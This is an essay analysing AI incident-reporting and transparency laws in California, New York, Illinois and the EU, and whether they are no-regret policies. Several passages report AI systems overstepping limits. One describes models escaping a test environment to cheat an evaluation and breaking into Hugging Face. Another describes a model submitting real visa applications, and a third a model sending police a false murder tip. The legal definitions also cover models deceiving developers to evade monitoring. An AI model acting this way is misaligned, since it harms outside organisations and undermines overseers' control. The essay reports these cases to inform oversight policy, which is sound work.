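# Whether AI incident reporting and transparency mandates are no-regret policies

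## What the mandates require and what "no-regret" means

AI incident reporting and transparency mandates are laws that require the developers of the most capable AI models to report certain dangerous events to a government and to publish how they manage severe risks. California enacted the first such state law in the United States, SB 53, in 2025. New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have since followed, and the European Union's AI Act imposes comparable duties. The three state laws mostly require developers to disclose information, and they set no safety standard that a model must meet before release.

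Supporters see the mandates' modest demands as an advantage. They argue that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree to find out, so a duty to report and publish is a "no-regret" policy, one that few people will regret whatever turns out to be true. The term has a fairly exact meaning, though, and whether the mandates fit it depends on what they require and what they are compared with.

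### Three instruments

The laws combine three instruments, and a verdict on one may not carry over to the others.

In an incident report, a company describes a single event to an authority, usually in confidence. What counts as an event varies a good deal. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. Safety frameworks and model reports are standing public documents that describe how a company decides that a model is too dangerous and what its tests found. The remaining instrument is disclosure of what a model can do or how its developer uses it internally, perhaps long before the public sees it.

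Each mandate could go wrong in a different way. A company that fears a lawsuit might not write a candid incident report. A company can publish a safety framework on time that contains only boilerplate. Disclosing that a company has a model far ahead of its competitors' helps both regulators and those competitors. So confidential incident reports might well pass a no-regret test that public disclosure of capabilities fails, or the reverse.

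### The state laws

The states are acting in a gap in American law. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad American duty on AI developers to publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour before it has done concrete harm. General laws cover some cases. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors, and all fifty states have laws on personal data breaches. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no breach and no effect on investors or consumers, may have no clear obligation to tell the public.

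California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the act's reporting section. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already runs a confidential portal for reports, which it describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

New York's legislature passed one RAISE Act in 2025 and then replaced it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text appears in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), though PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* records that an identical Senate bill replaced the Assembly bill before the final vote. Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according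 to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The provisions are those of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the Senate passed it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no later amendment in the House, which approved the bill by 110 votes to none.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that all three laws sort companies in the same way. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only the large ones must publish a safety framework or report on internal use.

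What they must report is a "critical safety incident", and the three laws share one definition with four branches:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make it work), or alters or steals them, without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
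4. A model deceives its own developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" is a term of art for a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also excludes information that anyone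 could find elsewhere in much the same form.

Three of the four branches therefore apply only after someone has been hurt or something destroyed. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the Californian definition covers events before harm only through its deception branch. Even under that branch, an event counts only if the developer judges that it demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which leaves the developer considerable discretion.

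The laws diverge more on procedure than on definitions.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
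| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Yearly summary to lawmakers | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Source | Counsel Stack; Merken and Scarcella for penalties | New York State Assembly | Illinois General Assembly |

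As of early December 2026, only California's reporting duty is in force. The states' deadlines differ in more than the number of hours, because they also start at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, it can start once the developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so a company cannot delay the deadline by leaving its internal inquiry unfinished.

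The report can be very short. Each state must provide a form that asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. The reporting sections don't require developers to identify a root cause or describe what they have changed since. New York's office may add requirements by regulation, and the state's statute mentions information from after an incident as one possibility. Members of the public can also file reports in all three states, but the authorities need only review those from developers.

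Few outsiders will read an incident report, because all three laws exempt the reports from public-records requests. Officials may share them within government. In California, they may send them to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and state agencies after "strongly" considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The public gets an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information. If very few incidents qualify in a year, anonymising them may leave little information in the report.

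The reporting sections contain no safe harbour, which would prevent a report from being used against the company that files it. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives every report directly and is the only official who can sue for penalties. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to the state's attorney general, who has the same power there. Neither state lets private citizens sue for a violation. The penalty clauses in both states name only *large* developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report but, on the face of it, faces no such penalty for failing to do so.

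The publishing duties require a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York and Illinois list the same ten topics for it to cover, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. The developer sets the thresholds itself, but the law penalizes it for failing to comply with its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to promise less. New York's wording is slightly stricter than Illinois's. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles"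 each topic, while Illinois requires it only to describe how the developer "approaches" each one.

When a frontier developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need only give a website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework. The report can be a section of an existing system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a model's release. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years. Materially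 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

"Deploy" in these laws means making a model available to a third party, so a model that a company uses only internally requires no transparency report, however capable it is. Instead, large developers confidentially send state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, as Cal OES quotes the statute, the developer specifies that other schedule and informs the state in writing. In New York and Illinois, the regulator must agree to it. These summaries are the closest the three laws come to disclosing what happens inside the laboratories.

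Illinois has gone furthest in checking what companies write. From 1 January 2028, when the state's framework duty also begins, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to judge whether it has complied. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result, and can see unredacted versions of published documents. The developer then has thirty days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Illinois also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report dangers or violations. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

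### The European Union's two duties

The EU AI Act contains two separate duties to report a "serious incident". Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones, to report to the AI Office, a supervisory body within the European Commission. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning applications in sensitive settings such as recruitment or medical devices, to report to national authorities. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes the Article 55 duty.

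Under the European definition, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is in some ways much broader than the American definition, because a single death qualifies however the system causes it, and a discriminatory hiring system could qualify even if nobody is injured. But Sidhu and colleagues note that the European definition rests primarily on harm that has happened and excludes near misses. An AI model that deceived its developer's monitoring but did no damage would fall under the fourth branch of the American definition if the risk was grave enough, but probably under no part of the European one.

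Article 73 requires providers to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if it involves a death, and within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* adds that the two-day limit also applies to widespread infringements, and that the Commission has proposed a lighter regime for sectors with equivalent reporting rules. Providers in those sectors would use Article 73 only to report violations of fundamental rights.

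The detailed rules for general-purpose models are in a Code of Practice. Signing it is voluntary, since providers may show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign take on much more than the American states require. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories commit to filing a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports include the timeline and chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model's part in it, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Signatories must also look for incidents in outside sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users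 and downstream developers a way to report them.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Fines for breaching them can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. For a very large company, the percentage sets the maximum, which is far higher than any fine in the state laws.

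In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 73* page shows, so it still applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Read literally, the Act puts the reporting duty in force before the category of systems it covers, and it is hard to see how an authority could enforce much before December 2027.

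### The voluntary federal practices

In October 2026, the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. Three months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) has wider definitions than any of the statutes. A control incident is an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and in doing so compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in oversight. A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".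 Neither definition requires an injury, and a control incident may stay entirely inside the company. The definition of a control incident excludes cases in which an agent followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in text it read, because the agent was acting on instruction. The last three practices advise companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly.

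### What "no-regret" means

Regret, in decision theory, is the gap between what an option delivered and the best that any available option could have delivered, given how the world turned out. Write *u*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of option *a* in state *s*. Then the regret of *a* in *s* is

*R*(*a*, *s*) = max over all options *b* of *u*(*b*, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*).

A "state" is one possible combination of all the facts the decision-maker does not know and cannot choose, such as how dangerous AI models will become and whether a disaster would give warning. An option's regret in a state is zero if no other option would have done better in that state, and positive otherwise.

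Someone who calls a mandate no-regret might mean any of the following:

- **Best everywhere.** The mandate has zero regret in every state. Whatever happens, no other available policy would have been better.
- **Never worse.** In every state, the mandate does at least as well as having no mandate: *u*(mandate, *s*) ≥ *u*(no mandate, *s*).
- **Good on average.** Weight each state by its probability, and the mandate's expected payoff is at least that of having no mandate.

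If the mandate is the best option in every scenario, it is never worse than no mandate, and if it is never worse, it is good on average whatever probabilities one assigns to the scenarios. Neither implication holds in reverse. "No-regret" usually means "never worse than doing nothing". The label is slightly misleading, because such a policy can still leave a great deal of regret if a better option was available.

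The phrase was already used in climate policy in the 1990s, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change applied it to ways of cutting emissions whose benefits, such as lower energy bills or cleaner local air, would cover their cost even without counting the benefit to the climate. Insulating a draughty building, for example, counted as no-regret if it was better than not insulating it, whether or not it was the best response to severe warming.

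Economists asked why, if such measures save money, owners had not already taken them. A good answer had to name an obstacle, such as a landlord who would pay for the insulation while the tenant pays for the heating. Disclosure raises the same question. If reporting is almost no burden to a company, it is not obvious why anyone needs a law. One plausible answer is that the lessons of a candid report mostly benefit other people, while the company that wrote it bears the embarrassment. But then reporting does burden the company, and a defender of the mandate has to show that society gains at least as much as the company loses in every scenario.

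### A worked example

Suppose a legislature can choose between no rule, a reporting mandate, and a stronger rule that makes release depend on meeting a safety standard. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, was a step toward the stronger rule. Suppose also that the world is in one of three states. The payoffs below are invented, and the regret of each option is in brackets.

| State of the world | No rule | Reporting mandate | Stronger rule |
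|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is low | 0 (1) | 1 (0) | −10 (11) |
| Risk is high and gives warning | −100 (80) | −40 (20) | −20 (0) |
| Risk is high and gives no warning | −100 (70) | −100 (70) | −30 (0) |

If the risk is low, the mandate produces reassuring evidence worth slightly more than the paperwork, while the stronger rule delays useful products without any benefit. If the risk is high and small accidents come before large ones, the reports let people prevent much of the damage. If the risk is high but the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, reports come too late and only the stronger rule helps.

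The mandate passes when compared with no rule, since it does better in two states and ties in the third. It fails against the stronger rule, which does better by 20 points in one dangerous state and 70 in the other. No option in the table is best in every state. A cautious legislator who wants to minimize the worst possible regret, an approach called minimax regret, would choose the stronger rule, whose worst regret is 11, compared with 70 for the mandate and 80 for no rule.

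To compare average payoffs, we need probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that the risk is low, with the rest split evenly between the two dangerous states. The mandate's expected payoff is then *q* − 70(1 − *q*), and the stronger rule's is −10*q* − 25(1 − *q*). The mandate's is higher only when *q* exceeds 45/56, or about 80%. With these numbers, two people who both prefer the mandate to nothing could disagree about whether the stronger rule is better still, because one thinks the chance of low risk is 90% and the other 70%.

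A small net loss in a single state is also enough to make the "never worse" claim false, but it barely weakens the practical case for the law. If the mandate's burdens slightly outweighed its benefits in the low-risk state, so that it scored −1 there instead of 1, it would be worse than no rule in that state and, strictly speaking, no longer a no-regret policy. It would still beat no rule on average unless *q* were above 30/31, roughly 97%.

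"No rule" is the right baseline if the legislature would otherwise have done nothing. Suppose instead that, without the mandate, it would have passed the stronger rule with probability *p* and nothing with probability 1 − *p*. In the state without warning, the baseline is then worth −100 + 70*p* and the mandate is still worth −100, so the mandate is worse if there is any chance of the stronger rule. In the state with warning, the mandate is worse only if *p* exceeds 75%. If a mandate makes a stronger rule more likely later, by building up evidence or a competent regulator, part of the stronger rule's payoff should count toward the mandate's value.

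The example also leaves out any state in which the mandate does serious harm. If confidential reports leaked and taught attackers something new, or if a regulator wrongly concluded from tidy filings that all was well, the mandate's entry could be far below the entry for no rule. Most of the familiar objections propose adding a row of this kind. A supporter can reply that the state is implausible, or can redraft the law to improve the mandate's entry in that row. These harms also seldom apply equally to all three instruments. A leak matters a great deal for an account of what an unreleased model can do, but hardly at all for a safety framework already on the company's website.

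## The case for: evidence that most camps would want

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked three scholars for advice on governing generative AI. Their advice appeared nine months later as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report endorsed no particular bill, but SB 53 follows the approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and outsiders check the claims. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, has since published a guide to implementing the law, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

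Both reports argue that developers know far more about their models than governments do, and that experts disagree about how dangerous those models are. They argue that new facts would change some minds and help people prepare, and that a duty to report them is a small burden compared with a ban or a licence.

### The argument step by step

In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model filed one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic had meant the model to fill in a practice copy of the form. When that copy failed to load, the model found the real one, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none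 of the applications, but Anthropic had the records, and the department had no obvious way of knowing that a model under test had written them.

Companies also publish less than they could. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness. The average score was 47% for disclosing risks, 31% for disclosing what the developers did to reduce them, and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models once in use. These figures predate the mandates. The report also notes that oil companies studied how their products affected the climate and did not fully share the results with the public, though it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

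But developers can be slow to learn what their own models have done. In July 2026, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. Hoefer notes that the company detected it only in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the time between detecting the tip and telling the police. Bommasani and colleagues accept that developers can disclose only what they know, so they want outside evaluators.

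On the second step, the California report draws on an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some harms from AI, such as scams and privacy violations, were already well documented in 2025, while the evidence on others, including AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, was growing but incomplete. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, and others thought society-wide harm could come within months. The Carnegie report finds that several hypothetical risks have since been documented, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and breaking into outside databases. It is still unclear how much damage models will eventually do.

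Policymakers therefore face what both reports call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may, in the words of the international report, "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence while the larger decision remains open.

### What the evidence is worth

The third step is that new facts would be useful to people who disagree. Two states from the earlier worked example make this precise. Having no rule scored 0 if the risk was low and −100 if it was high and gave warning, while the stronger rule scored −10 and −20 in those two states. A legislator who has to choose without further evidence should prefer the stronger rule if she thinks the chance of high risk is above one in nine.

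Now suppose incident reports reveal the true state before she chooses. The table compares a legislator who thinks high risk is unlikely with one who thinks it is as likely as not.

| | High risk 5% likely | High risk 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Choice without evidence | No rule | Stronger rule |
| Expected payoff without evidence | −5 | −15 |
| Expected payoff with perfect evidence | −1 | −10 |
| Value of the evidence | 4 | 5 |

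The evidence would correct the first legislator if she were wrong about the danger, and it might spare the second a needless rule. Both should therefore be willing to pay for the reports, even though they expect different results. This is the best reason to think a reporting duty could appeal to opposing camps without anyone being confused.

Real reports would be less reliable. Suppose they raise an alarm in 60% of the cases in which the risk is high, and never when it is low. A third legislator, who puts the chance of high risk at 20%, would choose the stronger rule without reports and expect a payoff of −12. With reports, hearing no alarm would lower his estimate to about 9%, so he would adopt the rule only after an alarm, and his expected payoff would improve to −10.4. The reports would still fail the "never worse" test, because there is an 8% chance that the risk is high, no alarm comes,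 and he scores −100 instead of −20.

Even the average gain depends on whether the legislator knows how often danger goes unreported. If the legislator who started at 50% took silence as proof of safety, his expected payoff would fall from −15 to −26, and he would have done better with no reports.

### What the evidence costs

Bommasani and colleagues expect the costs to be small. A company pays to report an incident only when one happens, and the law can require more documents after a serious event than after a minor one. Companies already have much of what a transparency mandate requires. The government mostly receives reports and does not have to monitor anyone continuously, though someone still has to read them. They mention an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, will spend billions of dollars over ten years on mandatory cyber-incident reports. That scheme covers critical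 infrastructure, so it is a poor guide to the cost of supervising a few AI laboratories, but it shows that receiving reports can be expensive.

The report comes close to a no-regret claim when it discusses trade-offs. Transparency can conflict with privacy, security, trade secrets, free expression and innovation, but Bommasani and colleagues argue that the AI industry is not yet at the "Pareto frontier", where getting more of one good thing means giving up some of another. More transparency could therefore be a Pareto improvement, making something better and nothing worse. A Pareto improvement rules out a loss to any person or value, much as a no-regret policy rules out a loss in any state of the world.

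They attach conditions, such as that a developer should warn whoever can fix a specific vulnerability before publishing it, and that sensitive commercial information may have to go only to a government that can keep it secure. They also put the cost at "minimal, if any", which is slightly weaker than a strict no-regret claim. Their claim is about well-drafted disclosure duties, and it has yet to be shown that the laws already passed are well drafted.

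It also raises the economists' question from the previous section of why companies don't disclose more if it would cost them almost nothing. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that competition may discourage it. A company that publishes its failures while its rivals stay quiet looks worse than they do. If everyone has to publish, customers and critics can compare companies, and the one with poor safety practices stands out instead.

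### Who wants the evidence, and why

People who fear a catastrophe want warning of it. The Carnegie report singles out recursive self-improvement as a concern, in which AI takes over AI research entirely and its abilities might then grow very quickly. It recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Hoefer cites similar advice from GovAI, an AI governance think tank, to extend the reporting regimes to near misses. People with these fears might also want much stronger rules, but they would rarely want less information in the meantime.

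People wary of regulation can prefer disclosure because it leaves the larger questions open. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the centre-right American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A duty to describe what happened goes out of date more slowly than a safety standard written for this year's models, which may be obsolete by next year.

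Developers also have reasons to support such mandates. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, objects in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules. He wants states to converge on common safeguards that Congress can later make national, which he calls "reverse federalism". One standard would save a company from complying with many, and it would bind competitors that might otherwise spend less on safety. OpenAI described its own new safeguards for training and testing models as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

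National security officials want early notice of AI incidents. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose leaders include the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, called incident notification "a critical national security obligation". If a model enters a government system by accident, a foreign intelligence service could use the same way in, so officials have a reason to want the incident reported even if the model did no harm.

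Researchers who study AI's current harms would like a public record. One of them, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, known for her audits of AI systems, was in the California report's writing group. The report says that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify a technology's harms, and concludes that disclosures should often be public. It also supports incident reporting because regulators can learn about harms that nobody thought to list in advance. Hoefer adds that insurers and courts could use the same record to judge which precautions work and which failures a company should have foreseen.

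The state laws give these researchers little of the evidence they want, because the incident reports are confidential and would seldom concern a discriminatory hiring tool or an abusive chatbot. Their reason for wanting it is a good argument for some kind of reporting law, but a weak one for SB 53.

### Two changes of position

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, but by 2026 it supported state efforts to align around the California, New York and Illinois laws. It stated this support in an undated policy agenda that appears to predate its July security breach. In that breach, two models escaped a test environment, reportedly to look for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation, and broke into Hugging Face. Existing disclosure rules did not cover the breach, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

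On 21 August OpenAI became the first major AI laboratory to ask California to make SB 53 stricter, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. In September Lehane added that developers should have to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose systems their models had broken into. OpenAI also endorsed mandatory outside reviews that month, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

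Lehane's essay lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported" and does not mention the earlier lobbying. Some observers suspect that the company wants an advantage over smaller competitors, but its request is still evidence against the idea that developers tolerate only duties that place no burden on them.

The White House's approach to AI regulation had been voluntary, at least in name, until 9 October, when Anthropic told the task force about the visa applications and other incidents. The same day, the task force announced that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the affected organisations and the public. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

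The demand has little legal force. Curi and colleagues note that the statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalty. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, not to a statute. Even so, Stan (2026) reported in mid-October, in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, that the task force had begun work and was telling laboratories to report incidents. At its first formal meeting, according to Hoefer, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process.

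These two episodes support the claim that facts change minds. An administration that preferred voluntary arrangements demanded disclosure within hours of receiving what was effectively an incident report. OpenAI's case is weaker evidence, because the company already knew about its breach and learned nothing from disclosing it. In both cases the facts came out without a state mandate, so the episodes show that incident reports can be influential, but not whether a law would have produced more or better ones.

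### From broad support to no regret

The coalition is broad, but some of its members are connected. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the Californian and the Carnegie reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, contributed to both. Another contributor to the Carnegie report now works for OpenAI, and a third works for the Californian agency that receives the incident reports. They did the work before they moved, so these connections are no reason to dismiss it, but they do mean that the researchers, the companies and the regulator should not be counted as having reached the same view independently.

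Public opinion is weak evidence for or against these mandates. The California report cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited, but those figures measure attitudes toward the technology, not toward reporting laws. Popularity can also be a poor guide to whether a safety rule works. The same report cites a 1984 poll in which 65% of Americans opposed mandatory seat belt laws, although federal safety officials now estimate that seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades.

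Even sincere support from every camp wouldn't make the mandate no-regret. Each camp would expect to gain, by its own values and its own estimate of the odds, but the camps may be counting on opposite outcomes. Suppose a campaigner thinks it 80% likely that incident reports will build support for a stronger rule, while an opponent of regulation thinks it 80% likely that the mandate will satisfy legislators and prevent one. If each would gain 10 points from being right and lose 10 from being wrong, each expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. Both therefore support the mandate, although one of them is certain to lose 10 points.

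The present coalition shows signs of such a bet. The Carnegie report says SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in American AI governance. Bailey also calls transparency a starting point, but he starts there because he thinks prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology. That reason would count against many of the rules that others hope the evidence will justify. There is a similar conflict over who should see the reports. An official may want them kept secret so that nobody can copy an attack, while a researcher needs them published.

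Agreement may also be easy because the law requires so little. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, giving up safety and liability provisions. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws also don't specify what evidence a developer must keep after an incident. A law that changes almost nothing will easily pass the "never worse than no rule" test, because its payoff is close to that of no rule in every scenario. The no-regret label therefore means less when the duty is weaker.

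But support has held even as some requirements have become stricter. The Illinois bill passed the state's House unopposed even though it requires annual audits. OpenAI backs that law and the audits Massachusetts is considering, though it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments nationally. So the weakness of the original law can't explain all of the agreement. A harder test of support would be a duty that exposes something a company badly wants to keep private, or a report that gives legislators a reason to stop a profitable product.

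Bommasani and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to analyse disclosures and use them in later decisions, so that transparency doesn't become a substitute for action. The state laws leave legislators to decide what, if anything, to do after a bad year.

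## The case against: cost, premature rules and advantage to large firms

Some of the best-known sceptics of AI regulation don't object to disclosure as such. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that Congress should override state regulation of frontier models. He added that federal lawmakers could consider "light-touch" rules of their own, including new transparency requirements (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, 2025). When asked three months later about a proposed national database of AI incidents, he warned that sweeping disclosure rules can backfire and produce little useful information. He preferred "a more focused approach on critical incidents" (Bloomberg Government, *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025), which is fairly close to the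 approach the state laws take.

Thierer and his allies worry about who writes the rules, what they cost a small company, and what legislators will add to them later. Investors also object on constitutional grounds that some of the mandates force companies to express opinions.

### What compliance costs

Many of the published cost estimates for American AI rules come from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, whose work Thierer cites. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart asked several leading language models to read the RAISE bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with it. He had used the same method three months earlier, in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), on a rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. That rule would have required quarterly reports from companies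 with advanced models or very large computing clusters. For Europe, *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might evade the AI Act, repeats two estimates from earlier work.

| Who made the estimate | Rule | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Proposed federal reporting rule | 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, or about 333 each |
| Language models, asked by Rinehart | The same rule | 280 to 1,140 hours per company in the first year |
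| Peko Wan, head of a crypto-payments company | The same rule | $570,000 to $815,500 per company a year |
| Language models, asked by Rinehart | RAISE bill as of June 2025 | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |
| Earlier work cited in *Red Teaming AI Policy* | EU AI Act as a whole | Up to €400,000 for some systems, or up to 17% of development costs |

All of these figures are estimates, not records of what companies have spent. Rinehart calls his own "heroic", and the models he asked gave figures for the federal rule that differed by a factor of four. The official figure may be no more reliable. Three trade associations told the Commerce Department it was much too low. Rinehart also cites a 2018 federal audit of 200 official paperwork estimates, in which one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

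The RAISE estimate is also for a more demanding law than the one New York enacted. The version given to the language models required outside audits and detailed testing records, and it barred the release of unreasonably risky models. The estimate may be a better guide to the cost in Illinois, which will require annual audits from 2028. The European figures cover many duties, and incident reporting is a small part of them.

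Even so, the top of Rinehart's range, 2,810 hours, is useful as a high estimate. At an assumed $250 an hour, more than double the lawyers' wage that California's own economists have used, those hours would cost about $700,000. If ten companies each spent that much every year, the total would be $7 million. The laws count $1 billion of property damage in a single incident as a catastrophe, so a mandate that cost $7 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of one such event by 0.7 percentage points. It is unknown whether the mandates achieve even that, but the direct cost of the paperwork is small enough that a sceptic would need to point to some further harm.

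The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* lists the exposure of trade secrets among the dangers of SB 53's public reports. The redaction rules reduce that danger but create more work for lawyers.

### Fifty sets of rules

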